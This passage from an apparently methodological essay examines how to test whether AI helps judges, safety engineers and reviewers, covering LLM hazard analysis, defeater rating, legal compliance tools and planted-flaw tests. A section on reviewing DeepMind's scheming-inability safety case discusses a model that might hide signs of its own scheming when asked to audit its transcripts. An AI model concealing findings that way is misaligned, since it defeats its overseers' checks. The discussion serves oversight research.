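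Both views can be right, because the first is about how the court treated the plaintiff and the second is about how well she can judge that treatment. Her rating is a proxy for two facts, whether the judge read her argument and whether the explanation gives the real grounds for the ruling, just as it is a proxy for the ruling's correctness. Feeling fairly treated may also have value in itself, since people who feel that way may find it easier to accept a loss, and a survey measures that feeling directly. But few people would want a court to create that feeling by giving a false explanation.

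An experiment could show how much ratings depend on the quality of a ruling. Researchers would write a sound ruling and one with a serious flaw, such as ignoring the plaintiff's main piece of evidence, and present each with and without an explanation. If the explanation raised trust in both rulings equally, higher trust would not indicate a better ruling. If it raised trust in the sound ruling and lowered trust in the flawed one, explanations would be helping people notice mistakes.

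### What surveys are good for

Surveys are the right method when the question is about people's experiences, habits or opinions. If a litigant says she felt ignored, researchers can't use an answer key to prove her wrong. A survey of the control group in the Pakistani trial showed how many judges already used generative AI, which the researchers needed to know to interpret their comparison. Public opinion also matters because courts depend on people accepting their rulings, so a court may have reason to avoid even an accurate AI system if the public opposes it.

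Twelve British judges told Solovey and colleagues that relying on AI summaries might erode their analytical skills, particularly in the lower courts. Judges in Shenzhen, China, whose courts use a language model to draft reasons, said the model helped most with moderately complex cases. They found it unnecessary for simple cases and not good enough for very complex ones. Neither group's statements establish that AI assistance has these effects, but researchers can use them to decide what to measure. For example, a trial could randomise AI assistance separately for simple, moderate and complex cases.

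Surveys of what participants expect from AI can also help researchers interpret a trial. Aalto University's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* describes a placebo effect that may have skewed many studies in favour of AI. If judges who expect a lot from an assistant improve much more than sceptical judges, expectations may account for part of the gain. Giving some judges a sham assistant would test this better, but would hardly be acceptable in real cases.

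The most obvious way to improve studies of perceived fairness is to ask people whose own cases are at stake, and Sargeant calls in her policy brief for studies in real settings rather than invented ones. A tribunal could choose at random which appeals get an AI summary, tell the parties, and survey them after the hearing but before the decision, because people who have just lost may call any process unfair. It could then have independent judges decide a sample of the same appeals again, and check whether the parties gave higher fairness ratings in cases where those judges agreed with the result.

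## Case reports and small studies from safety assessment

Suppose a company wants to sell a robot that helps elderly people at home. A safety assessor has to judge which hazards the robot creates, how likely and how serious each is, and whether the company's safety case is sound. A safety case, or assurance case, is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a main claim, such as "the arm will not injure the user", into smaller claims and supports each with evidence, such as test results.

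Competent assessors can disagree about a system's safety. In *The Competence Shadow*, a theoretical paper, Siddique (2026) rates the danger of a robot arm moving unexpectedly as low in a supervised factory cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic, and critical in the home of someone with dementia who may not react to a warning. Siddique also expects five experienced engineers analysing the same system to draw five different fault trees (diagrams that trace an accident back to its possible causes).

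### Waiting for accidents

An accident can show that an assessor missed something, but a lack of accidents proves surprisingly little. Suppose accidents happen independently, at a constant rate of r per robot per year. The chance of seeing none in n robot-years is:

P(no accidents) = e^(−rn)

The 95 percent upper bound on the rate is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Setting e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3, so:

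upper bound ≈ 3 / n

After 1,000 robot-years without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as 3 per 1,000 robot-years. To support a claim of 1 per 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 accident-free robot-years, such as 3,000 robots running for ten years. A robot that just met the claim would have only a 5 percent chance of passing this test, so a robot has to be much safer than the company claims to be likely to pass. The company also can't modify the robots during those ten years, because a software update could change the accident rate.

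It would take even longer to find out whether AI improves the assessments. If AI assistance led to robots with one accident per 10,000 robot-years instead of two, researchers would need about 230,000 robot-years in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Even this figure is too low, because one assessment covers every robot of the same design. Comparing one design assessed with AI to one assessed without it would show which design was safer, but not whether the AI was the reason, so researchers would need many designs in each group.

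The selective labels problem arises here too, because accident records leave out the hazards that an assessor spotted and the company removed.

### AI in hazard analysis

Researchers have therefore mostly asked experts to judge the AI's output. *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) describes an early experiment using systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that looks for ways a controller can create danger by giving a command at the wrong time or not giving it at all. Diemert and Weber asked ChatGPT 78 yes-or-no questions about three versions of a water heater, such as whether opening a valve too early could overheat the water.

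The two authors labelled every word of the answers themselves. They found something useful in 64 percent of the answers and something incorrect in 59 percent. As the heater became more complex, the share of incorrect words rose from 11 to 36 percent. Their labels agreed with a kappa of 0.89, but they calculated this after discussing their differences and changing some labels, so it does not show how closely two independent experts would agree.

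No analyst did the same work without ChatGPT, so the experiment did not measure how much ChatGPT helped. It could have helped more than the labels suggest, because Diemert and Weber noticed that reading its explanations, including the wrong ones, led them to further insights.

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, came closer to a comparison. They used ChatGPT to repeat parts of published expert analyses of a car's automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. When ChatGPT did the whole job from one short request, it missed some of the dangerous commands the experts had listed. When experts reviewed its output at each step and asked follow-up questions, the result included everything on the published lists and more. Two expert teams checked the findings.

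But other people had compiled the published lists earlier, and questioning ChatGPT at every step took more time and skill than the other ways of using it. A team that spent the same hours on the lists without ChatGPT might also have added to them.

The same problem affects a more recent study of software that plans radiotherapy for cancer patients. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) looked for ways the process could go wrong that two earlier expert analyses had missed. Their team, which included three medical physicists and three software developers, used four language models to generate 190 possible failures. After the team removed duplicates and vague or irrelevant suggestions, 79 new ones remained. The riskiest was that staff might skip a quality check because they assumed the software had already done it. Two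 groups of users in South Africa found this plausible, although they already had safeguards against it.

The people who prompted the models also decided which suggestions to keep, and nobody ran another round without AI. They had all worked with the software for at least three years, so they might have thought of some new failures anyway. Only three of the 79 exceeded an earlier study's threshold for high risk.

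The models and the experts also scored each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales and multiplied the results. A higher score is worse on every scale:

| Average score | AI | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Likelihood | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Difficulty of detection | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Product of the three | 110 | 36 |

The AI was more pessimistic than the experts and also put the risks in a different order, so scaling its scores down would not remove the disagreement. The paper's measure of agreement implies that, given two failures, the AI and the experts agreed about which was riskier only about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The experts settled their scores by consensus, so it is unclear how often two separate expert teams would have agreed.

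Language models also have trouble rating risks in cars. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on industrial cases in which a car's motor produces power that the driver did not ask for. Engineers rate how often the situation arises, how severe the harm would be and how easily people could avoid it, then use an industry standard to convert the three ratings into a risk class. GPT-5.5 scored highest on a measure that gives rare classes as much weight as common ones, but it reached only 0.261 out of 1 and chose the right class in 41.5 percent of cases.

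Asking the models to reason step by step made one dangerous mistake more common. Of the cases that the engineers had put in a risk class requiring special safety measures, the models classified 41 percent as needing none, up from 15 percent.

The reference standard in this study is stronger than in most. Certified engineers wrote the original analyses, two others reviewed each case, and a senior engineer settled their disagreements. The two reviewers agreed on about 90 percent of the ratings, far more than Siddique's five fault trees would suggest. Agreement was probably easier because they were reviewing finished analyses rather than writing their own. No engineer worked with a model, so the study shows where the models are weak but not whether an engineer who used one would notice its mistakes.

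### How an AI draft could narrow the search

Siddique describes four reasons why an engineer who checks an AI system's list of hazards may search less widely for others. The list gives the engineer an idea of what kind of thing counts as a hazard. Checking the listed hazards takes time she could have spent looking for missing ones. She may doubt a hazard that the AI did not list. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also give her less time.

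These losses multiply in Siddique's model. As an invented example, suppose a robot has 100 hazards, of which the engineer would find 60 alone and the AI would find 50. If the first three effects each leave her with 70 percent of her ability, she keeps 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34 percent of it. Instead of finding 60 percent of the hazards the AI missed, she finds about 21 percent:

AI's list first: 50 + 0.21 × 50 ≈ 60

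separate lists, then merged: 50 + 0.60 × 50 = 80

With the AI's list in front of her, she does no better than she would alone. If she writes her own list before seeing the AI's, the two lists together cover 80 hazards, provided that she and the AI do not tend to miss the same ones.

Nobody has measured these effects in safety engineering. Siddique, for example, estimates that engineers spend 60 to 70 percent of their effort checking the AI's work, but offers no data. A trial could measure the effects by giving some engineers the AI's list at the start, others the same list after they had written their own, and a third group no list but the same amount of time. Researchers could compare the groups without knowing every hazard. They could pool all the hazards that anyone found, ask experts to remove the spurious ones without knowing where they came from, and count how many of the rest each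 engineer had found. The count would omit any hazard that every group missed.

### Finding gaps in safety arguments

A safety case can fail even if the engineers have listed every hazard, because the evidence may not support the claims. Engineers call a reason to doubt part of a safety case a defeater. *CoDefeater* (2024) tried ChatGPT on two safety cases and reported that it showed promise for finding defeaters. But an AI system can write hundreds of objections, and someone has to decide which ones matter.

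Experts may not agree on that. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed two reviewers' ratings of 171 AI-written defeaters for the safety cases of a car's adaptive cruise control and of the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. One defeater was that the collider's case relied entirely on a single monitoring system to detect a dangerous loss of the beam. The reviewers rated how well each defeater described a flaw, located it and explained why it mattered.

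The reviewers' kappas ranged from 0.44 down to −0.02. The lowest was for the explanations in the cruise-control case, where they gave the same rating 56 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent expected by chance. With reviewers like these, whether a study finds that AI writes good or poor defeaters could depend on who rates them.

Rohlinger and colleagues trained software on the defeaters (objections) that both reviewers had rated the same. The software rates defeaters more consistently than the reviewers did. But its training data leaves out every defeater that one reviewer found convincing and the other did not, and those are the ones assessors most need help with.

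### Three lawyers as the standard

Assessors also have to judge whether a system follows the law. In *PASTA*, Yang, Kim and Yoon (2026) built a tool that compares an AI system's description with regulations such as the EU AI Act. The tool can check a system against five laws in under two minutes for about $3. To test its accuracy, they hired three lawyers through the freelancing site Upwork. Each lawyer spent almost nine hours on a much smaller set of comparisons.

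The lawyers scored 324 pairs, each with one section of a system's description and one article of law, on a scale from 0 (no violation) to 5 (severe violation). The researchers treated the median of the three scores for each pair as the right answer. PASTA's score was within one point of the median for 94 percent of pairs.

This is a weak standard because the median can hide disagreement. If two lawyers score a pair 0 and the third scores it 5, the median is 0, and the lawyer who may have spotted a serious violation has no effect on it. The lawyers' ICC for violations was 0.59, so they often differed. The 94 percent figure is also less impressive than it looks, because most violations were minor. A tool that gave every pair a 0 would be within one point of the median whenever the median was 0 or 1. PASTA tended to underestimate the severe violations, which matter most.

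The choice of material also favoured the tool, because the researchers picked the sections in which PASTA had found the worst violations on average. The test therefore provides little evidence about problems in the sections that PASTA had rated as clean. When the researchers counted PASTA as a fourth rater, the ICC rose to 0.62, which they interpret as a sign of reliability, but it would also rise if PASTA and the lawyers misread the Act in the same way.

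Twelve AI practitioners who tried PASTA found its reports clear and useful. The study had no group that worked without PASTA, and the practitioners were not legal experts, so the accuracy figures measure only the tool's performance.

### Reviewing a frontier developer's safety case

Developers of the most advanced AI models have started to write safety cases of their own. Google DeepMind argued in one that its AI could not scheme, meaning secretly pursue goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how outside reviewers examined that safety case.

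The reviewers could check whether the argument was complete and whether its conclusions followed. Two of them each took one branch of the argument, looked for defeaters in every element, and then criticised each other's work. They objected that the main claim in the developer's case was incomplete, some terms were inadequately defined, some steps were unjustified, and some defeaters were unanswered.

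Such a review can show that a conclusion does not follow from the evidence. Reviewers would also need to inspect the test results or repeat the tests to find out whether the evidence is correct. It is hard to tell how much each gap matters, since an undefined term might be a slip or might hide a real weakness. The two reviewers started on different branches, so their work does not show how often two people would independently find the same gaps. The ratings of AI-written defeaters suggest that this might not happen often.

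AI could help with parts of this work, such as finding undefined terms. But there seems to be no published comparison of how well people review a frontier developer's safety case or risk report with and without AI. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that earlier research used language models to write safety cases and look for defeaters, but not to automate the review.

A developer that uses a model to check evidence about the same model runs into a circular argument. Suppose the staff ask a model to read 100,000 transcripts of its own tests and report any signs of scheming, and it reports none. The model probably reported honestly if it cannot scheme, but it may have hidden what it found if it can. The staff can therefore trust the report only if they already know that the model cannot scheme.

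People could read a random sample of the transcripts instead. If they found no signs of scheming in 3,000 of them, the upper bound on the rate would be 1 in 1,000 by the 3/n rule. That still allows for about 100 such transcripts in the full set, and the bound holds only if the readers would recognise scheming.

### Planted flaws

A planted-flaw test could measure whether AI helps reviewers. It is a kind of known-answer test:

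1. Researchers take safety cases that experts consider sound and insert a known fault into some of them, for example by deleting a piece of evidence or replacing a test result with one from an older version of the system.
2. They decide at random which reviewers may use AI.
3. They compare how many of the planted faults each group finds, and how many false alarms it raises on the cases without a planted fault.

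The false alarms are necessary because a reviewer who objected to everything would find every fault.

Nobody seems to have published such a test of safety arguments with and without AI. In other fields, tests of AI alone show that results depend greatly on which faults are planted. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model examined 24 medical prediction models with planted flaws, such as a risk factor whose effect the researchers had reversed. It found 23 of them and missed the smallest reversal. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), two AI graders found only 62 and 58 percent of 553 faults inserted into research claims. Ordinary software found every planted fault in both studies, but its programmers knew what kinds of fault to look for.

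Planted flaws may also differ from natural ones. *From FIPS to FPGA with LLM Agents* (2026) tested AI reviewers on designs for encryption hardware. Some of the natural flaws were mechanisms missing from the design, while each planted flaw was a random change to a single line. In a safety case, too, altering a number is easier than imitating a hazard that the whole team forgot.

This could make a planted-flaw test misleading if an AI draft narrows reviewers' attention in the way Siddique fears. In this invented example, researchers would think of planting 40 of the 100 flaws that real safety cases contain:

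| Flaws found | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of a kind that researchers would plant | 20 | 32 |
| 60 of a kind that nobody would think to plant | 18 | 6 |
| All 100 | 38 | 38 |

The test would show detection rising from 50 to 80 percent, even though reviewers with AI find no more flaws in total. They also find more familiar flaws and fewer unfamiliar ones, and other checks are more likely to catch the familiar ones.

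Old safety cases would provide more realistic flaws. *CoDefeater* mentions a major aviation accident that investigators attributed partly to flawed reasoning in the safety case for a low-altitude warning system. Researchers could give reviewers the original safety cases from accidents like this one, mixed with safety cases that have held up, and see who finds the flaws. They would have to use accidents that could not be in the AI's training data, which rules out most of the famous ones.

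Even this test would cover only disputes about whether the argument is sound. Two assessors could accept every figure in the care robot's safety case, including one serious injury per 10,000 robots a year. One might approve the robot because it lets thousands of people stay in their own homes, and the other might reject it because a nurse would injure fewer people. Neither would have overlooked a flaw, so a test that counts flaws would give them the same score.
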